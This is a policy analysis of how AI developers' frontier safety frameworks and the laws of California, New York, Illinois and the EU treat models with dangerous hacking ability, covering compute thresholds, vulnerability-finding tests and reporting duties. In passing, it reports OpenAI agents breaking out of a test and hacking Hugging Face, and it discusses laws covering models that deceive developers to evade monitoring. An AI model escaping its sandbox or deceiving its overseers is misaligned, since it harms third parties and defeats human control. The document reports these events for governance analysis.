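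Google DeepMind tests for the level with "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold below it. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the level and plans a response. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift in 2025, but the company judged that it had not reached the level.

If a model crosses a threshold, Google DeepMind may release it only after an internal body has reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The safety case can take rival models into account, so the company may conclude that its release adds little risk if another company already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards. This reasoning is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer applies it, each release lowers the standard for the next.

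The framework recommends only moderate security for the weights of models that reach its cyber capability level, although it acknowledges that well-resourced states might want those weights. The stated reason is that defenders could use AI to respond to a theft, so stricter security is probably not worth the cost. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, judges the April 2026 version an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

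### Anthropic's policy and its missing cyber threshold

Anthropic published the earliest of the three frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched capability levels to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy's sketch of a future level mentioned cyberattacks as one area where AI might become the main source of national security risk.

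Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* never made cyber operations a full threshold. The 2024 and 2025 versions, including the one from May 2025, listed them as a capability under investigation. Anthropic promised to consult experts and test its models for the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but it did not tie any required safeguards to the results. It first activated its stricter protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because of the risk of chemical and biological weapons.

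The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. Hacking ability equal to Astra's would not by itself cross any of them. Anthropic says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that other policies cover other dangers. By "catastrophic" it means harms such as the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic does test its models for hacking ability, but the policy doesn't specify what result would require a response.

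Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It argues that if only careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. It now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

### Whether crossing a threshold means telling a government

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
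|---|---|---|---|
| First framework | December 2023 | May 2024 | September 2023 |
| Cyber threshold in late 2026 | High and Critical | One level, based on uplift and severe harm | None |
| Effect of crossing | Safeguards at High; a halt at Critical until the company has specified adequate ones | Safety case and internal review before release | Not applicable |
| Models reported in the cyber category | Several at High from February 2026; GPT-6 Astra at Critical | Gemini 2.5 Pro at the alert threshold (2025) | Not applicable |

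OpenAI's required responses to a High or Critical cyber rating do not include notifying a government. The company chose to announce Astra's rating publicly and said it would work with government agencies to test the model. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers model reporting and the external reporting of safety incidents.

In 2025 Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company could therefore choose not to share information about a model that crossed the threshold if it decided that its safeguards had dealt with the risk. In its 2026 framework, the company adds that it may involve governments in risk assessment "where appropriate."

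Anthropic made the firmest promise, saying in its 2024 and 2025 policies that it would notify the US government if a model needed more than its standard protections. Hacking ability could not trigger the stronger protections, so it could not trigger the notice either. The July 2026 policy no longer contains the promise. Anthropic handles legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents.

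Governments would have trouble basing mandatory reporting on these thresholds. The same model could be rated Critical by one company, fall below another's threshold and fit none of a third's categories, and each company can rewrite its definitions. The frameworks would be more useful as a source of evidence. An official could require developers to submit the test results behind each rating, with the harness and number of attempts, and apply a single public threshold to all the results.

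## 2024 to 2026: the argument over compute as the trigger

A developer can test a model's hacking ability only after training has produced a testable model. In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued that regulators also need a measure they can use earlier, and that training compute was the best one available. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the American and European thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Most later writers have built on one of these two papers. Since April 2026, much of the new evidence has concerned hacking.

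### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute as the trigger mainly on practical grounds. A developer can easily estimate training compute before training starts, so a regulator can ask for precautions during training, such as better protection for the weights. A cloud company can also confirm the figure from its own records.

They also argue that the compute threshold is hard to evade without weakening the model. A developer could train a model to score badly on one hacking test while keeping nearly all its ability, but cutting training compute and changing nothing else would make the model weaker and less dangerous.

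Training cost rises in step with compute, so a high threshold exempts universities, start-ups and most other small developers. This protection weakens as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a training run that costs $70 million today would cost $7 million in just under six years.

Heim and Koessler want compute used only as a first filter, not as a measure of risk. They compare it to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the large-scale risks of their services. The user count determines only which companies must make the assessment, and the response depends on what they find.

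Hooker objects that no government has justified the compute threshold it chose. Researchers can predict a model's loss from its compute fairly well, but they have a poor record of predicting particular abilities, so a government that tries to set a threshold where danger begins is largely guessing. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about what a threshold is for. Their reply is more convincing for a duty to notify than for expensive duties. Hooker also notes that skill at generating code has improved fairly predictably with compute across ten orders of magnitude, so hacking may be easier to forecast than most abilities.

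### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. Hooker cites a public leaderboard of open models, where the best scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. But the leaderboard compares models by size, not training compute, and a small model trained on a great deal of text can use more compute than a larger one. A compute threshold depends on how quickly the training compute needed for a given ability falls.

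Suppose the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations would need 10^26 ÷ 3^t operations after t years, which equals 10^25 after about 2.1 years (t = log 10 ÷ log 3). A model with that ability could then fall below California's threshold of 10^26 and only just reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. After another 2.1 years, a model with the same ability could fall well below both.

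The real rate is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Source of the figure | Time to fall tenfold | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10^26 |
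|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of both ranges | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3× | The example above | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6× | High end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 10^24 |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months | 4 × 10^22 |

Other estimates are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its 60× estimate on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability and finds a rate higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

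The estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely publish their training compute, and partly because benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. Researchers also dispute what the figures measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scales. In the paper's experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. An average rate may therefore overstate how much a small developer gains. This matters less for a threshold of 10^25 operations, because a developer training just below it still works at a very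 large scale.

Heim and Koessler reply that better algorithms are not a form of evasion, because they arrive gradually and across the whole industry, and that regulators can lower the threshold in response. The threshold may not have to fall as fast as the compute needed for a given ability, because defenders improve too. In the threefold example, officials would also have had about two years' notice from reports on the first models with the ability, though this helps only if someone uses the time to repair software.

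### Distillation, specialised models and avoidance

Distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given ability much faster than ordinary research. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A developer that matched that ratio today could distill a model trained with 10^26 operations into one well below both thresholds.

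Compute thresholds give better warning of a new ability than of its spread. A developer must train the larger model before anyone can copy its ability into a smaller one, and that developer would have to report the larger model. Officials would then learn that the ability existed, but not necessarily who had copied it, particularly if a different company had done so.

Specialised models raise a different problem, because an ability might appear in one of them first. Hooker notes that coding models typically need less compute than general language models. Heim and Koessler say that a separate threshold for one field makes sense only if compute tracks risk in that field and few developers exceed the threshold. They doubt that biology meets these conditions, since biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models and many groups can afford that.

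A separate threshold is also easier to avoid. Hooker points out that a developer could avoid the lower American threshold for biology by keeping biological sequences below half of a model's training data. A threshold for hacking models would have the same loophole, because a developer could mix in enough ordinary text to make the model count as general.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers another reason to find ways to use less compute. For a reporting duty, this incentive is probably weak, because the paperwork costs little compared with a large training run, and the cost of the run already gives developers a much stronger reason to save compute. The argument is stronger where crossing the threshold brings outside audits or delays a release.

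### Computing spent after the main training run

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage. They note that fine-tuning normally adds about 1% to the total, and the most they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They accept that later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like an unimproved one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

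They answer that developers can improve larger models in the same ways, sometimes with better results, so the models' ranking stays roughly the same. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues similarly that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, and that new dangers will probably appear in those models first.

GPT-5 was an exception. An analysis from September 2025, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on later-stage training of a smaller model. GPT-5 was still clearly better, scoring 2.65 on the scale that Ho and colleagues devised, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. That gap equals about a year of progress by the leading models. The same analysis predicted that GPT-6 would reverse the pattern. Even so, GPT-5 weakens the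 advice to count only pre-training and makes the European Commission's decision to count later stages look wiser.

Compute that a model uses while answering is harder to include in a threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding it to any measure of performance, because developers can trade it against training compute. But users decide how long a model works on a problem, so a developer can't know before training how many attempts a patient attacker will later pay for. *Beyond Training* notes that even the most detailed defence of the European threshold treats enforcement at this stage as an unsolved problem. It still considers training compute useful for picking out models to examine more closely.

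Anthropic's tests of groups of AI agents show how much the compute used to run models can matter. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company set agents running on Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, while agents that shared information found 266 using 27 million. The tests cannot separate the effect of the extra compute from that of sharing information, but neither change would have added to the models' training compute.

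### Small models and the flaws Mythos found

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to selected organisations. It described old flaws the model had found in widely used software, including the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Several companies then tried to find the same flaws with other models.

The most widely cited attempt was by Stanislav Fort, whose company, AISLE, runs its own AI system for finding flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight cheaper models the one function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, along with an explanation of where its input came from. All eight found the flaw in a single attempt without tools. Results on the OpenBSD flaw were much more mixed. One small model produced a full explanation of the problem, while another labeled the code safe.

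Fort later gave six models both the faulty and the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. All six reported a flaw in the faulty version every time, but three also reported one in the repaired version every time, so their results did not show that they could tell the two apart. Only one model was right in every run.

Choosing the function in advance also removed most of the search. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested this step in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the same simple prompt and ran each one eight times on each flaw, first with the whole file and then with only the relevant function. Models named the right function as their main finding in three of the 80 whole-file runs. When given only the FreeBSD function, the three closed models recognised the flaw in every run, and the open-weight Qwen 3.6-plus did so in seven of eight. Semgrep did not run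 Mythos under the same conditions, so the test shows how hard the search is, but not how Mythos compares with the other models.

A harness can do much of that search. In AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, a simple program used small models to scan whole codebases and repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look. In Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 examined code in sections under one standard procedure. Both reproduced the FreeBSD finding in all three runs, only Opus reproduced the OpenBSD one, and neither fully reproduced two others. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a researcher whose harness found previously unknown flaws using commercial models and the open-weight GLM 5.1.

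These companies mostly sell security systems, so they have an interest in showing that the system matters more than the model. They also knew which published flaws they hoped to reproduce. The previously unknown flaws that APNIC's researcher found are better evidence in this respect, because nobody could have designed the harness to find them specifically.

Some of the models in these tests were certainly far below any legal threshold. The smallest model in Fort's test uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token. By the usual formula, its developer would have needed about 460 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI estimates that the model took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, a model from 2020. So models that no compute threshold would cover can find at least some serious flaws when given a suitable harness.

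Anthropic tested whether its models could turn flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs scripts into working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of its 250 trials (72%) and Opus 4.6 in two of its 250 (under 1%). According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, each model had five attempts at each of 50 known flaws, every trial began with a crash that someone had already found, and the testers had removed some of the browser's main defences. The test therefore measures skill at building exploits, not how often either model could break into a complete browser.

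Fort's models could discuss how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but he says they did not show they could exploit it from start to finish. Executive Order 14110's cyber example required both discovery and exploitation. In April 2026, there was good evidence that small models below the compute threshold could discover vulnerabilities, but weak evidence that they could exploit them.

### Mid-tier and open-weight models

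By August the gap in exploitation had narrowed. Johnson reports on tests by XBOW, a company that uses AI to attack clients' systems with permission. In these tests, cheaper models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, performed very well at many hacking and exploitation tasks. Six months earlier, such models had struggled with moderately complex tasks and often got lost. XBOW also compared models with and without the target's source code, and found that interacting with the running system often mattered more than reading the code. Anthropic's result applies to one kind of target, and XBOW rated Mythos excellent at finding flaws but less effective at exploiting them.

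XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, emphasised price. Ten independent attempts at a 10% success rate give a 65% chance of at least one success, so a model with that rate can beat one that succeeds half the time but costs ten times as much.

But a model that is cheap to run may have taken a lot of compute to train. One of XBOW's "middle class" models, Grok 4.5, followed Grok 4, which had the largest training run known to Epoch AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) shows that price per task is a poor guide even to how efficiently a model runs, because prices also fall when companies compete or chips improve. The paper adjusts for this by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can host, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. For example, if the price of a task fell tenfold in a year while chips became 1.49 times better value, other improvements would account for about a 6.7-fold fall.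 Even the adjusted figure doesn't measure how much compute a developer would need to train a new model with the same ability, which is what matters for a threshold.

Semgrep's later comparisons also need care. In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th of 17 set-ups at finding a common web flaw that lets one user access another's data, behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run. But Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method and ran it inside a product designed to look for many kinds of flaw. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* used the same applications, instructions and scoring for every model and found that GLM-5.2 beat Claude. The harness still varied between models, so the result compares combinations of model and harness.

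The broadest test comes from the British government's UK AISI. It included both specific cyber tasks and simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Because the comparison uses release dates, it measures how quickly an ability spreads but doesn't show how much training compute either group of models used.

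This gap may matter more for a reporting rule than the long-run trend in algorithms. UK AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. On these figures, a government that learned of a new hacking ability on the day a closed model came out would have had four to seven months to prepare. Under the quarterly schedule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, test results could have arrived two months after release, using up a large part of that time.

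### Thresholds that move

Almost everyone agrees that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date, but there are good reasons to move it in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so that it keeps covering models with the same abilities. They also let more small developers cross it, which is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, probably too many for a small office to examine closely.

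Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act both set a compute threshold and told officials to update it. Heim and Koessler thought officials should consider a change at least every couple of months. They also described an automatic version, which would keep the threshold at a fixed fraction of the compute used for the largest model, such as a tenth. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach 1.25 × 10^27 after two years. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need only 1.1 × 10^25 by then. The threshold would be more than 100 times too high to cover a model trained with that much compute.

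This kind of relative threshold is therefore better suited to giving a government early notice of new abilities than to tracking existing ones, such as hacking.

Hooker proposes ranking each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that worry the government, and examining the top 5% to 10%. This would give officials a predictable amount of work and make them examine current models as well as future ones. But a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered, because the model's rank would depend on what rivals released. Companies could also lower the cut-off by releasing many minor models. If 200 models came out in a year, the top 5% would be ten models, and adding 200 minor ones would make it 20.

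Another option is "effective compute", which corrects for better algorithms directly by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain from better methods. A model trained with 10^25 operations using methods four times as efficient as a reference model's would count as 4 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler advise against using it for regulation because there is no agreed way to measure the gain, a developer can measure it only after training, and the figure could expose trade secrets. Capability tests have some of the same problems, which Congress had to weigh in 2026.

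### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws on frontier AI stop sorting models and instead cover large developers as companies. Policymakers had mostly argued about whether to regulate AI models or the ways people use them. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

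Placing the reporting duty on the company would solve several of the problems with using compute as the trigger. If a covered developer distilled a large model into one below the compute threshold, the duty could apply to both. The developer could not avoid the duty by moving compute from pre-training to a later stage, or from training to inference. Officials could also ask about unreleased models and about experiments whose compute doesn't count towards any model's total.

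The law would still have to define a large developer, and the obvious measures are revenue, research spending and total compute. A trigger based on company size also gives officials a reason to ask about every model a developer makes, but no way to decide which to examine first, so they would probably still need compute or test results. California's SB 53 already combines revenue with compute.

A reporting threshold based on compute or company size would not cover a small group that downloads an open-weight model and builds a good harness for it. The model's original developer could still warn the government through its own report, if it is large enough to be covered and within the government's jurisdiction.

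## 2025 to 2026: reporting duties in US states and the European Union

After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, binding duties to report on large AI models came from the European Union, which had adopted its AI Act in 2024, and from California, New York and Illinois. All four laws use training compute to define which models they cover, and all four require developers to assess the risk of cyberattacks. Hacking ability alone can bring a model under the European law, mainly through the Commission's power to designate models, but not under any of the state laws.

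### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also covers a developer who "intends to use" that much compute, so the duties can begin on the first day of training.

A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The duties depend on size:

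- **All covered developers** must publish basic facts about each new model when they release it, such as its intended uses and any restrictions. They must report critical safety incidents to the state and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks.
- **Large developers** must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company, normally every three months.

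The quarterly summaries are the only routine reports that go to officials. They could give the state some early warning, because a company may use a model internally before releasing it. But they cover only the risks of that internal use, such as a model getting around its overseers, and leave out what customers or thieves might do with the model.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies that count as large. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company with a model above the threshold must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause for failing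 to do so.

### Where cyberattacks enter the law

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

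The law therefore covers a model that helps a person make a weapon, but it covers cyberattacks only if the model conducts them more or less alone. If a criminal group closely directed a model through an attack that caused $2 billion in damage, the attack would probably fall outside the clause. Executive Order 14110 had no such limit, and neither does Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, so a developer's own framework may cover a danger that the state's definition leaves out.

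Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data could count towards the $1 billion. A fall in a company's share price does not count.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower still, because most of it requires actual harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury, and a catastrophic risk qualifies only once it has caused harm. The exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. But if thieves copied the weights of a model with exceptional hacking ability, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to injury, death or a catastrophe.

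In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a state hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the hack, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

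### Enforcing a company's own cyber threshold

SB 53 also covers hacking ability by legally requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Each framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that follow. A developer can now be penalized for breaking commitments it could previously ignore without legal consequences.

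The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 concerned a cyber threshold. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated High for cyber security. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disputed the accusation.

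A company can reduce this legal risk by making its promises vaguer. SB 53 doesn't prevent that, but a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the amendments as largely aligning the Act with California's law. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

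Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 into law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so California's was the only one of the three in force in December 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
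| Compute trigger | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | Over $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
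| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

All three states define catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost identically, so the gaps in California's cyber provisions recur in the other two. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the compute trigger mirrors the one in Executive Order 14110.

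The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's period begins when a developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the period can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and Illinois uses the same test. If a developer has good grounds on March 1 to believe that its model has carried out a catastrophic cyberattack, but confirms this only on March 20, its New York and Illinois reports are due on March 4. If discovery means confirmation, its California report is due on April 4.

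New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. Before a company develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must file a statement of its owners, offices and contacts. It must also pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. Neither law sets out grounds for refusing a properly completed filing, which distinguishes registration from licensing. Officials can use the filings to identify which companies to contact after an incident, but the filings don't describe what the companies' models can do.

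New York's law gives officials more room to add duties. The new office can write regulations and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could perhaps ask large developers for the results of their hacking tests without new legislation. It probably couldn't extend the duty to smaller models, because the statute sets the compute threshold.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent third party each year from 2028 to check whether it has substantially complied with the law's transparency and framework requirements. The auditor can see unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy.

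The law requires the auditor to examine the company's compliance and internal controls, but not to retest the model. An audit could find that a developer skipped a hacking test it had promised to run. The auditor might not notice that a test was run with poor tools or too few attempts unless the framework had specified those details.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. Besides notifying the European Commission, the developer must, under Article 55:

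- evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- report serious incidents to the EU AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders

The Act imposes these duties regardless of a company's revenue, including on foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. It exempts free and open-source models from some of its other requirements, unless they are classed as having systemic risk.

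The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts. It must consider the factors listed in Annex XIII, which include test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, the size and quality of its training data, and how many people and businesses use it. A model with unusual hacking ability could therefore come under the law despite low training compute.

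The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. This is much broader than California's definition. An attack that shut down a regional power grid and damaged it beyond quick repair could qualify without causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, whether or not a human directed the model.

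The duties for new models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Companies that had a model on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to bring it into compliance. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

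The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times what California could seek for a single violation. The recall power is also much stronger than anything in the state laws.

### Cyber offence in the EU's Code of Practice

The Act doesn't explain how to test a model for hacking ability, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives some detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Those that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

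Signatories to the EU code of practice must assess every model with systemic risk for four named risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code describes cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by making attacks much easier for malicious people or greatly increasing the attacks' impact. Its examples are automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation. The description includes models that help a person carry out an attack, which the state definitions largely omit.

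The code also requires a developer to set out the model's risks and safeguards in a model report and give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases. EU officials should therefore learn about a model's strong hacking ability at about the time of release, if the developer's tests were good enough to find it.

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines that depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to tell the AI Office about serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes theft of a model's weights, which a developer might not have to report in California, even if the stolen model was its best at hacking.

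### One model under four laws

Suppose a large US developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. After training, the developer's testers find that the model can discover and exploit flaws in widely used software. Nobody has misused the model, and it has caused no harm. The developer plans to sell access in both the United States and the EU.

| Law | Must the developer tell a government? | Reason |
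|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Half the compute threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | Half the compute threshold |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | No | Half the compute threshold |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within two weeks | Five times the compute threshold |

The developer would have to notify the Commission because training the model takes more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the hacking results. Training passes that threshold when it is a fifth complete, long before anyone can test the finished model. If the developer has signed the Code of Practice, the Commission would learn of the hacking ability later, through the model report. The developer would not need to file an incident report, because no incident has occurred.

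If the company sold the model only in the United States, it would not have to report the model to any of these governments. California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models, but a good test score does not count as such an incident.

California's whistleblower protections are slightly broader because their definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model, although the employer must still be a frontier developer. If a company has trained one model above 10^26 operations and another below it, an employee responsible for safety incidents can warn the Attorney General about the smaller model, and the company cannot lawfully retaliate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. New York's law has no such protection, and the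 Illinois version covers only models above the threshold.

If the developer used another 6 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, total training compute would reach 1.1 × 10^26 operations and all three state laws would apply once in force. The company would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments on release, and in California it would also have to cover the model in its quarterly reports on internal use. It would still not have to send the hacking results to state officials as a separate report. Officials could read the published summary, but the company may redact details to protect its trade secrets, public safety or national security.

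At 5 × 10^24 operations, the model would not normally trigger automatic notification in the EU either. The Commission could still designate it based on the test results if it learned of them.

Lowering the state thresholds to 10^25 would bring the original model into the public reporting system. To get the test results to state officials before release, legislators would also have to require a report when a model reaches a certain level of ability, whether or not it has caused harm.

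### The federal effort to override state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of the three laws had yet passed in final form.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. In it, he told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome state laws and to make states that had them ineligible for some federal broadband money. Commerce's list was to include laws that might force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state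 laws.
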